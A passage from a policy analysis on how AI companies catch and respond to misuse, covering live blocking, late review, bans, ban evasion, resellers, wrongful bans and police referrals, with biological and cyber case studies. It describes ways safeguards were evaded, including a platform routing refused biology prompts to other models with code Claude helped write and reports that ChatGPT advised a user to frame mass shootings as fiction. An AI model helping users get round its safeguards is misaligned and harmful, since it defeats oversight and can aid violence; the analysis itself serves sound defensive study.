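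A long intrusion into one organisation can also leave plenty of time for a warning. Half of the espionage cases in Kutscher's figures lasted at least 122 days before discovery. A warning on day 30 would have shortened each of those by three months or more, though it might not have prevented most of the harm.

Later review can prevent only some resale of access. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that one group passed access to another in 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022. The median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours to 22 seconds, because the first group often installs the second group's tools as it breaks in. Later review can't prevent a hand-off that fast, though it may stop what the second group does next. Stolen logins stored for future sale are easier to deal with, because cancelling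 them makes them useless to buyers.

Preventing a quick theft requires blocking the model's response live. CrowdStrike saw one group go from taking over an account to stealing data in less than five minutes. If that group had relied on a model, banning the group the same afternoon would not have prevented the theft. A ban would also come too late to prevent a working attack on a newly published flaw, because the user can launch the attack as soon as the model delivers it.

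The three-hour takeover in the ShinyHunters case falls in between. An automatic monitor that suspended the account within an hour could have interrupted it, but a review that took until the next day would have been too late. Automatic suspension may also interrupt legitimate security testers, but that seems acceptable if they can quickly show that the network's owner has agreed to the work.

Live blocking becomes more important as criminals stop encrypting their victims' files. An extortionist who plans to encrypt files must still do so after copying the data, and a warning at that point can still save the victim's systems. Unit 42 (2026), the incident-response arm of Palo Alto Networks, reports that ShinyHunters and another group have moved to extorting victims over stolen data alone. In those attacks, the criminals can make their demand once they have stolen the data.

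## How much time biological misuse leaves, and what can interrupt it

A person who gets working attack code from a model can run it within minutes, but instructions for growing a pathogen do no damage until somebody follows them in a laboratory. A biological attacker therefore still has most of the work to do after receiving the model's response, and much of it involves people outside the AI company who may notice that something is wrong.

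### From an answer to an attack

| Stage | What takes time | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Choosing an approach and working out what it requires | The AI company |
| Materials | Finding a source, ordering and waiting for delivery | DNA manufacturers and other suppliers |
| Equipment and workspace | Setting up a laboratory or getting into an existing one | Suppliers, landlords, laboratory managers |
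| Practice and production | Learning to handle living material and repeating what fails | Colleagues, neighbours |
| Testing | Finding out whether the product does anything | Colleagues |
| Release | Preparing and carrying out the attack | Police, then hospitals and health agencies |

How long the laboratory stages take depends largely on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate how long a beginner needs to acquire each kind. Learning basic manual techniques takes days with a supervisor and weeks without one. Learning to carry out a whole procedure, or to recognise common problems, takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience.

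Jia and colleagues at SecureBio argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the quicker skills, so inexperience is a weaker barrier than many assume. They point out that about 131,500 people earned biology degrees in the United States in 2022. But most of those students had teachers, working equipment and a lawful reason to order supplies. Someone learning in secret has none of these and will probably take longer.

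Chemical weapons leave less time to intervene than biological ones. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), on the website of the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained person can make a chemical agent by following the recipe. Danzig was describing what he had learned from a Japanese cult that tried to make both.

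### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek calls its biological programme the most extensive yet discovered among non-state groups. Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), a study based on interviews with leading members, some of them on death row.

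The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, ordered the production of botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, after the group did badly in Japan's 1990 elections. Within months, members were spraying large volumes of liquid from trucks near an airport, the parliament and two US naval bases. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. In 1992 the cult turned to anthrax, and in 1993 it released material in Tokyo, again with no known harm to anyone. It had also been developing chemical weapons, and in 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin.

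Bleek thinks both failures most likely happened because the cult never had a harmful strain of either bacterium. Even with one, it would have had serious trouble growing the bacteria, protecting its own members and spreading the product. The head of the programme had studied virology at doctoral level but had no practical feel for bacteria. The cult was also careless, and kept going after its tests on mice had shown no effect.

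These five years don't show how long a biological attack takes. The first attempted release came only months after Asahara's order, because the members skipped most of the checking. A more competent group might have taken longer to attempt a release and then killed people. In its monitoring plan, Redwood Research imagined a small team of non-experts, "perhaps like Aum Shinrikyo", who get stuck during production and could get past the obstacles with a model's help. A patient adviser, for example, might have told the cult in 1990 that its product was harmless.

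There were plenty of signs. Members had murdered a lawyer who represented relatives of the cult's followers, his wife and their baby son. In 1993, neighbours of a cult building complained of a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling around it. Police visited and collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack in 1995. If a company had referred someone in that building to the police for asking how to grow anthrax, the police would have had a reason to test the samples at once.

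The police interrupted the programme once, by accident. In autumn 1990 they arrested three of the cult's leaders for land fraud. The cult assumed that a raid would follow and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, and it didn't revive the biological work until 1992, more than a year later. The cult also chose not to order its bacteria from the established collections that supply researchers, apparently because investigators could have traced the purchase, so purchase records made the work harder even though nobody was checking them.

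### Where outsiders can still step in

An attacker today might order DNA from a company that makes it to customers' specifications. In synthesis screening, the company compares the order with the sequences of known pathogens and checks who the customer is before shipping anything. This happens after the AI model has responded and works regardless of where the customer got the information, so it can stop even people who used a downloadable model.

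DNA screening protects only against orders placed with companies that screen. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) argues that the misuse cases Anthropic published in September expose gaps in DNA screening and in US federal rules for risky research. Screening also doesn't help against someone who doesn't need to order DNA. Aum got its anthrax bacteria from a sympathiser, so there would have been no DNA order to screen.

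DNA order records can be useful even when the order passes screening. The DNA company sees a plausible purchase by a plausible customer, while the AI company sees a worrying conversation with someone who, as far as it knows, has bought nothing. Neither may justify much action on its own. Police who receive a referral can ask suppliers whether the same person has placed an order, which helps them judge whether the person is fantasizing or has started work. They can only do this if the AI company can give them a real name or address.

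Colleagues and safety officers at universities and institutes may notice unapproved work, but they are a poor safeguard when the institution wants the work done.

Police can act at any stage if they have grounds to search, but a long project doesn't guarantee them much time to respond. In June 2026, Brazilian police arrested a farmer after OpenAI told the FBI about messages he had exchanged with ChatGPT over almost two months. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), which republished a BBC report, says the police believed he planned to kill his young son by 20 June. They arrested him on 19 June, three days after the state police received the information. They found four bottles of unidentified substances in his house.

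Nobody has shown that this was a poisoning plot. In September, the police were still waiting for test results and prosecutors had not charged the man, who denies meaning any harm. If the police were right about the date, though, the arrest came after two months of conversation, with one day left.

Public health surveillance is the last of these checkpoints. Doctors and laboratories report unusual illnesses, and health agencies look for clusters. By then the release has happened, so surveillance can't protect the first people infected, but early treatment and isolation may protect others. An attack may also be hard to recognise. Anthropic points out that chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that one group of its users was working on, circulates naturally, so a deliberate release would be hard to tell from an ordinary outbreak. If a company had already reported which pathogen a user was asking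 about, health officials would at least have something to test for.

### Thousands of messages, and an application in an hour

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five biological cases. It says the people involved are working scientists and doesn't allege that any of them intended harm, so it withholds their names, institutions and countries. The report presents the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers are getting around Anthropic's controls, and explicitly not as evidence of an imminent threat.

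In one case, a researcher outside the United States used Claude for several weeks to plan research on how highly pathogenic avian influenza (bird flu) adapts to mammals and why it causes severe disease beyond the lungs. Such work can help health agencies recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it can also help someone create one. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about the scientific literature, study plans, data and drafts. Anthropic discovered the work in May 2026 and judged it to be at a very early stage.

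Live blocking provided much of the protection in this case, even though the case seems suited to late detection, with a long exchange and most of the laboratory work still to come. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked this type of research, so all of the exchanges took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic judged their help to be "primarily clerical". If the same person had spent those weeks with a model capable of expert-level biology, detecting the misuse in May might have been much too late.

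The ban may not have delayed the research much either, because losing an assistant that helps with data and drafts is only an inconvenience to a working laboratory. The researcher's data suggested that the group probably had physical samples of the virus, so it had already passed one of the stages at which a supplier could have stopped it.

In the other case, someone used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The application was for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox, and came from a state-associated laboratory that said it had high-containment facilities. The proposed research aimed to identify viral genes that switch off part of the body's defences, and to confirm that removing one of them weakens the virus. Because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, Anthropic's classifiers let the requests through. The same knowledge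 would be just as useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the genes' effect.

No realistic review could have caught this before the user had the finished grant application. But the funding decision and all the experiments were still to come, so any harm was probably years away. An AI company can do very little in that time, however, if the laboratory's own government supports the work.

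The account also shows how resellers interfere with later review. It belonged to a service that passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, and it exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A monitor that adds up suspicious signs by account would have combined all these customers' work. It might have missed the one customer of concern, or flagged several harmless customers because their unrelated projects looked suspicious together. When the company closes such an account, everyone using it loses access, but the company may never learn who they were.

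Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for misuse. Reading the conversations more closely may not show which efforts are dangerous, because the scientists themselves may not know. Most of the thousands of researchers at the Soviet weapons organisation Biopreparat believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

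### Whether models shorten the laboratory work

The best evidence on how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks modelled on the steps of producing a virus. All of them could search the internet, and about half, chosen at random, could also use the leading models of the time with the safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught either group how to do the work.

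Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% and 12%. More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), and they did so about six days sooner. They also tended to get further through the other procedures. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

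So few people finished that, even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues also supplied a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, so the trial left out two of the stages where a real attacker could lose months or attract attention.

Hands-on skill may not have been the main obstacle, as the result first suggests. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) later analyzed the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models often gave wrong advice on a planning step that people could have done entirely on a computer. For one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people with AI as requesting the right materials. Only 29 of them used the right materials and method in their last attempt, and 12 succeeded. The success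 rate among people with a workable plan was about 41%, nearly twice the 21% implied by the original count.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes they found, and expect a new trial might show a larger benefit. That seems likely, although nobody can estimate its size from the old data. More than half of people with a workable plan still failed, and better planning advice would not necessarily have helped them.

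Models have already helped beginners considerably with biology work that can be done at a desk. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with access to models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts had also taken four of the tests without AI, and the novices with models outscored them on three. The models often scored even higher on their own, so the novices weren't using them as effectively as they could have.

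In the same study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards. The study used models from 2025, and some companies now block far more biology requests. Together, the two experiments suggest that the 2025 models had largely removed the information barrier for a determined beginner but had barely lowered the practical one. It is uncertain how long the practical barrier will last, and neither experiment tested the models people use today.

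### What the extra time is worth

The laboratory trial is some evidence that bans can still prevent a lot of biological harm. Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or nearly 900 each over the eight weeks. If an attacker needed help in the same way, a ban after two weeks would deny them about three quarters of it. By then, a monitor would also have had hundreds of chances to notice them, although questions about routine laboratory work may never look suspicious enough to flag.

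But the number of prompts may be a poor measure of how much help a person needs. Participants who used the models more heavily were not measurably better at growing cells, the only task on which Hong and colleagues could test this. People who are struggling may ask more questions, though, so the later answers weren't necessarily useless. The reanalysis gives a stronger reason for doubt, because 31 participants with AI chose the wrong materials or the wrong method in the cloning task. One or two correct answers might have fixed this, and those answers would have stayed in their notebooks after any ban. That is much closer to the case Redwood Research thought unlikely in 2024, where a handful of very good answers is enough.

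A ban also stops the company from seeing what the user does next. If someone gets a workable plan in the first week and loses the account in the second, the laboratory work may go on for months without the company's knowledge. Only someone else can use that time to intervene, and they have to know about the case. Maariv's *ChatGPT נפל בפח הכי פשוט* describes accounts that had asked models how to make toxins and biological weapons and in some cases had received alarmingly accurate answers. The accounts lost access, but the authorities never heard about them. The long delay before biological misuse causes harm is therefore mainly a reason to refer cases to the authorities, since a ban alone leaves most of that time unused.

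Referrals depend on a police force that is willing to act. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that makes a similar distinction. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but it mostly can't stop a state programme, which other governments have to deter. A state laboratory can buy equipment openly, employ people who already have the skills and continue for years after a ban. The AI company can usefully tell its own government what the laboratory is working on. Anthropic makes this point about one of its toxin cases, in which a researcher disclosed details of a national programme while asking Claude to keep the progress reports vague.

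Late detection is a valuable second barrier, but the size of the possible harm is another reason not to rely on it alone. Suppose that models give real help to 20 serious attempts at a biological attack over several years, and that later review, suppliers and police together have a 95% chance of stopping each one. If the attempts are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through. If live blocking also denied nine out of ten of those people the help they needed, and they failed without it, the chance would fall to about 10%.

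Better models could weaken that second barrier by speeding up laboratory work, but I think they would have a larger effect on how many people succeed.

Suppose that an attempt takes six more months of work after the AI's last answer, and that the company and the police need three weeks to respond. If AI cut that work to two months, they would still have time. But if it also raised the share of attempts that succeed from 5% to 20%, each attempt they missed would be four times as likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues warn that their results don't cover models connected to tools that automate laboratory work. Such tools could change both the time an attempt takes and its chance of success.

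Anthropic has concluded that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. Vetting would also help when misuse is detected late, because the company would know which person and laboratory to ask about while the experiments were still under way. It would help less in cases like the bird flu research. That researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context, so checking only whether the laboratory was real would probably have let the work through.

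## Closing accounts

Banning a user is often the quickest way for an AI company to respond to misuse, because it needs nobody else's cooperation. The ban ends the help the user gets through that account and makes them spend time and money to come back. It can also lead investigators to other accounts, since when they close one they usually look for others with the same payment card, device or project.

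Under Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, people on individual plans can still log in and export their data after a ban for breaking the usage policy. This is fair to someone who would otherwise lose years of notes through a mistake, but it also lets a misuser collect anything they forgot to save.

### Warn, suspend or ban

Under its published procedure for developers who build products on its models, OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If a developer's traffic repeatedly reaches the high-risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the high-risk requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the developer loses access to GPT-5.

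A week is reasonable for a developer who has to find one troublesome customer among thousands, but it is far too long to stop an intruder who can steal a database in an afternoon. OpenAI can act faster against individuals if the developer labels each request with a safety identifier, a code that stands for one end user. It may hold back a suspicious user's answers while it runs more checks, and it blocks the identifier when it is confident of a violation. But the identifiers are optional, and a blocked customer may get a new one by signing up again with another email address. OpenAI leaves it to the developer to prevent that.

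A warning gives an honest user a chance to explain, but it also alerts an attacker, who can then save their work and open another account. In the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer temporarily suspends a suspicious account, and warns and then bans the user only if the requests continue. The suspension interrupts the model's help before the user has to choose what to do next. If reviewers of ChatGPT conversations confirm a serious enough offence, OpenAI aims to skip these steps and revoke access immediately.

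A company can also leave the account open and answer with a weaker model. Doing this silently would avoid alerting an attacker, but honest users would get worse answers without knowing why. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic had agreed to disclose when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns.

### How many accounts, and when

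A group of Russian freelancers used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic linked nine accounts to them, eight of which had been used only for ordinary freelance work. If it had closed only the ninth, the group could have continued the same day from another. Closing all nine also cut off legitimate work, and would have punished someone uninvolved if one of the links was wrong. Anthropic says that in its weapons cases it banned every account it could link to the people involved.

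Finding those links takes time, and the group keeps getting help in the meantime. Suppose a group has ten accounts, each receiving four harmful answers a day, and a project with 30 days left. If the company immediately closes the one account it knows about, it denies the group at most 120 answers. If it watches for five days, finds all ten accounts and closes them together, it lets 200 answers through but denies the group 1,000. Waiting makes sense against a fraud campaign made up of thousands of small steps, but it is far too dangerous if any of the 200 answers could complete a weapon.

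Monitoring an account instead of closing it is much less risky when the model is already refusing the dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI probably wouldn't have learned this if it had closed the account after the refusal.

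### A virology platform that returned within days

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus. Such research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. This project concerned the virus's ability to spread and evade immunity, and would take place at a military institute. Anthropic had blocked every exchange about the application but investigated anyway, because it was worried about the research and the institute. Because live blocking exposed this user, the case is better evidence about bans than about late detection.

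The request came from a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent their traffic through the United States and hid its content by using a service with zero data retention. The platform's developers also used Claude outside that service, through resellers and fake accounts.

Anthropic banned all the accounts it had connected to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and with governments. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the scientists were still reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention.

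Before the ban, the platform was already sending a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. After the ban, the developer changed the platform to route biology prompts to more permissive models. A test sent the new version prompts that Claude normally rejects, and failed if any reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developer had presented as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

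The ban seems to have denied the platform only a few days of help. The most worrying requests then went to other companies, which may or may not look for them. But Anthropic recognised the operator's new accounts and so learned more about the research. Someone was using Claude to edit write-ups of the chikungunya work that emphasised how the altered virus had lost functions rather than gained them. Anthropic concluded that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal. That is useful for a government to know, even if no AI company can stop the work.

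### A rocket group with an offline toolkit

Anthropic also found a group in northern Yemen that was developing a guided rocket and two sets of longer-range missiles. The group used Claude in place of software engineers, with one instance writing guidance code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. The group hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all.

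The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. This suggests the group still depended on Claude for difficult engineering, so a ban before the test might have delayed it considerably. By the time Anthropic closed the accounts, the group had built an offline simulation toolkit that runs without Claude.

Anthropic says that banning the accounts in its weapons cases "shut down the whole operation". In this case, "operation" can only mean the group's use of Claude. The ban denied the group help with new code and future failed tests, but the group kept the toolkit, the earlier code and the hardware. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had fielded a working weapon. It acknowledges that it saw only part of the programme, so it probably can't tell how long the ban delayed the work.

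### How often banned users come back

AI companies have published little about how many banned users return. The most detailed figures come from Wikipedia. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) covers 8,551 people who opened a new account after a ban and then lost that one too. They typically waited four days and 20 hours before opening the new account.

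| | First account | Account opened after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Median time active | 18 days | 3.5 days |
| Median number of edits | 15 | 6 |

The first account made 15 edits in 18 days, or 0.83 a day. The second made only six edits in 3.5 days, but that is still 0.72 a day when we include the gap before it opened. Combining medians is rough, but it suggests that someone who kept returning at this rate would lose only about an eighth of their output. In 31.8% of cases, the new account lasted longer than the old one.

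The users who returned had also been harder to catch the first time. Malicious users who didn't return had typically lasted only four hours before their ban, and they swore more and chose cruder usernames. An AI company may likewise find that bans remove careless users more effectively than patient ones.

These figures can't give a return rate for Wikipedia, let alone for AI services, because they leave out everyone who returned without being caught. That group may be large, as Niverthi and colleagues cite a Reddit statistic that moderators identify only 10% of ban evaders. Returning to a paid AI service should take longer than returning to Wikipedia, where accounts are free and need no identity check. But a Wikipedia vandal has to work in public, where any editor may recognise them.

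Studies of social media look more encouraging. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) examined 165 removals of 101 influencers. A year later, Google searches for them were 63% lower than they would otherwise have been, and visits to their Wikipedia pages were 43% lower. Temporary bans also reduced attention.

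Little of this carries over to AI misuse. A banned influencer loses an audience that takes years to rebuild elsewhere, but someone banned for writing malware only needs another model that is good enough to write it.

According to *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023), people banned from Twitter were five times as active on its rival Gettr as a matched group of Gettr users. Some of that difference is expected because the matched group could still post on Twitter. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) compares two communities that Reddit closed. A few very committed members drove the growth of the conspiracy community's new home, while most of the active members of the other community, which mocked fat people, became less active after they moved. How committed users are to a project may therefore predict whether they continue it elsewhere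 better than how strict the ban is.

### Where they go instead

In 2024, OpenAI banned a covert influence operation it calls A2Z. Anthropic later caught an operation using Claude, and OpenAI linked that operation to the same people after reading Anthropic's published account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes Stop News, a Russian operation that returned to ChatGPT after its 2024 ban. It made fewer images with ChatGPT than before and used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video tools.

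Strict live blocking also displaces users. Anthropic says the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber skills by training on its answers, but gave up because of the model's safeguards. Zhipu's employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, specifically because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. A company that guards only its newest model may therefore shift misuse to its own older ones.

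A banned user can also buy access from a reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identifies 17 unofficial services whose customers included the researchers who wrote 187 academic papers. People with no verifiable identity ran 15 of these services. Such services attract customers with low prices and access from restricted countries, so most buyers are probably not misusers.

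However, someone who moves to one of these resellers after a ban might pay for a leading model and get a much weaker one. The researchers tested eight models through three of the resellers, using 24 endpoints (the connections a reseller sells as access to a named model). Eleven failed a check designed to identify the model behind them. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service, but about 37% through the resellers.

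### Making it harder to return

OpenAI says it may ban a user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. But the attacker in the 2026 Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada had a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI closed the first. Know-your-customer checks are the most direct remedy. Anthropic asks some users for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and asks businesses for their legal name, address and registration number (*Identity verification on Claude*). It also requires verification when it sees signs of resale or of use from unsupported countries, and bans accounts that fail.

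Identity checks can keep a banned person out only if the company knew who they were when it banned them. If the first account required only an email address, its owner can open a second one under their real name and pass the check honestly. Checking everyone at the start would solve this, but millions of harmless users would have to hand over their documents. A reasonable compromise is to require identification from anyone who wants to use the most dangerous capabilities, and from anyone under serious suspicion before the company decides whether to ban them.

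Even a genuine ID shows only who someone is. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a stricter standard from US guidance, under which companies that make DNA should verify that a customer is "a legitimate member of the scientific community". That check might keep out a lone attacker with a real passport, but it wouldn't have kept out many of the virologists on the chikungunya platform. A reseller can also pass the check itself and then sell access to anyone.

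Matching devices and payments requires less effort from honest users, but determined groups know how to avoid it. Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of copying Claude's reasoning on a large scale, used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and home internet connections that hid their origin. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set of accounts. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them before acting, instead of banning them one by one.

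A banned user who returns under a new account will find the work itself harder to disguise. Niverthi and colleagues trained a simple model to compare accounts' wording and the pages they edited. After a new account's first three edits, the model could distinguish returning users from harmless newcomers fairly well, with an AUC of 0.85. An AI company has much more text to compare, and someone who returns to finish a project will probably ask about the same code or the same virus. This method works only if the company has kept some data from the banned account. It can also mistake two colleagues on one project for the same person, so it is better used to choose accounts for review than to ban them automatically.

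*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) notes that switching between new accounts may create unusual patterns that a provider can detect. Operators try to avoid detection. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a Chinese group whose plans for Facebook included backup accounts and keeping each account's activity separate.

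Companies could also share their bans. OpenAI recognised A2Z's move to Claude only after Anthropic had caught the operation and written about it, and a private warning in 2024 might have helped Anthropic find it sooner. But if companies copied one another's bans automatically, one mistake could shut an innocent person out of every major model. It would be safer for companies to share the evidence, make their own decisions, and be required to tell one another when a ban turns out to be wrong.

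### Wrongful bans

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) shows a large increase in both bans and successful appeals in the first half of 2026. The table compares that period with two earlier ones, using figures from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), a January 2026 update by Anthropic, and *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a blog post that quotes the update.

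| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. The totals include people who used Claude from an unsupported country or broke other terms of service, so they aren't a count of dangerous users. Some of the growth may come from the large networks of fake accounts that Anthropic has been closing.

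The number of innocent people among the 11.4 million is very uncertain. If every successful appeal corrected a mistake, there were at least 42,000. If the 11% success rate applied to all 11.4 million, there would be 1.2 million. That is almost certainly too high, because the owner of a thousand fake accounts has little reason to appeal. A company could narrow the range by having reviewers re-examine a random sample of bans that nobody appealed.

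A ban can also affect people who did nothing to attract suspicion. The blog post warns that a whole company can lose access to Claude at once. One employee's unusual research project might therefore interrupt the work of hundreds of colleagues. OpenAI's safety identifiers can limit a block to one person, but OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an identifier, so a developer can't simply ask for a reversal if the customer turns out to be innocent.

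Biologists and security researchers are most at risk of losing their accounts by mistake, because their ordinary work looks like misuse. OpenAI's special access programme lets life scientists explain their work before a classifier flags it. This is better than having to appeal in the middle of an experiment, although a student or a small laboratory may find it harder to qualify than a large company.

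Companies sometimes close accounts without judging the user's intent. Anthropic banned the researchers in its two toxin cases for using Claude from unsupported regions, which is much easier to establish than whether someone is making a weapon. But a scientist with peaceful aims can lose access for the same reason, and an appeal based on the value of the research wouldn't help.

### Measuring whether a ban worked

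To assess how much misuse account closures prevent, a company should measure how many banned users return, how long they take, and how much help they get once they are back. It can learn very little about prevention from the number of accounts it closes.

A company that relies only on its own records can badly overestimate how much harmful help its bans prevented. Suppose it bans 200 misusers, each of whom would have received another 100 harmful answers. It catches 60 of them returning, after they have received 20 answers each. Its records show that the group got 1,200 answers instead of 20,000, so the bans appear to have prevented 94% of the help. But if another 60 returned unnoticed and got all 100 answers each, and 40 more got equally good help from another model, the bans prevented only 44%.

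A company can estimate how many banned users return unnoticed by banning its own testers and counting how many of their new accounts it recognises. It can also time how long the testers take to return, as Clymer and colleagues propose. Information from other providers can reveal some of the banned users who moved elsewhere.

The share of users who return within 7, 30 and 90 days is more useful than the average time to return, which leaves out everyone who hasn't returned yet. On Wikipedia, the gaps before users returned varied widely, with a standard deviation of 255 days. A company that deletes its records after a month would recognise few of the people who return later than that.

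The help that banned users get after they return is the hardest to measure, because counting messages doesn't show how useful they were. The chikungunya researchers got help with editing after the ban, while the platform's developer got working code for sending biology questions to other models. Reviewers would have to judge what each contributed, including what the code let people get from those models.

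## Reporting a user to the police

When a ban isn't enough, the police can still question the user, seize weapons or warn the intended victim. But a referral can send armed officers to the home of someone who was only venting anger.

The best-documented cases involve people who told a chatbot about shooting or killing someone. These cases matter here because the company knew something the police didn't, even if the model gave the person little help.

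### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenarios involving gun violence. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", according to a letter from its vice president for global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026).

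Staff seem to have disagreed about this. The Wall Street Journal reported that some were alarmed enough to consider alerting the police, according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, the province of British Columbia alleges that reviewers recommended contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them. This allegation, which no court has tested, relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

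The user opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting banned users failed to catch. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises two Mother Jones investigations. They report that ChatGPT advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction, and suggested improvements to an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer.

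OpenAI accuses the people suing it of quoting the conversations selectively. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI says ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of her requests and urged her more than 500 times to seek professional help. Both accounts could be accurate, since a model can refuse most requests and still answer a few that matter. OpenAI also says that she wrote that she would use another AI model after a series of cautious replies in autumn 2025, and that her ChatGPT use then fell by more than 90%. If she did switch, OpenAI would have had much less to detect in the last months before the attack.

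On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, before killing herself. Dozens of people were injured. OpenAI discovered the second account only after the RCMP announced her name, as paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reported. OpenAI then gave the account to the police.

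O'Leary's letter of 26 February says that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under its revised criteria if it discovered the account today. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

### What a referral could have changed

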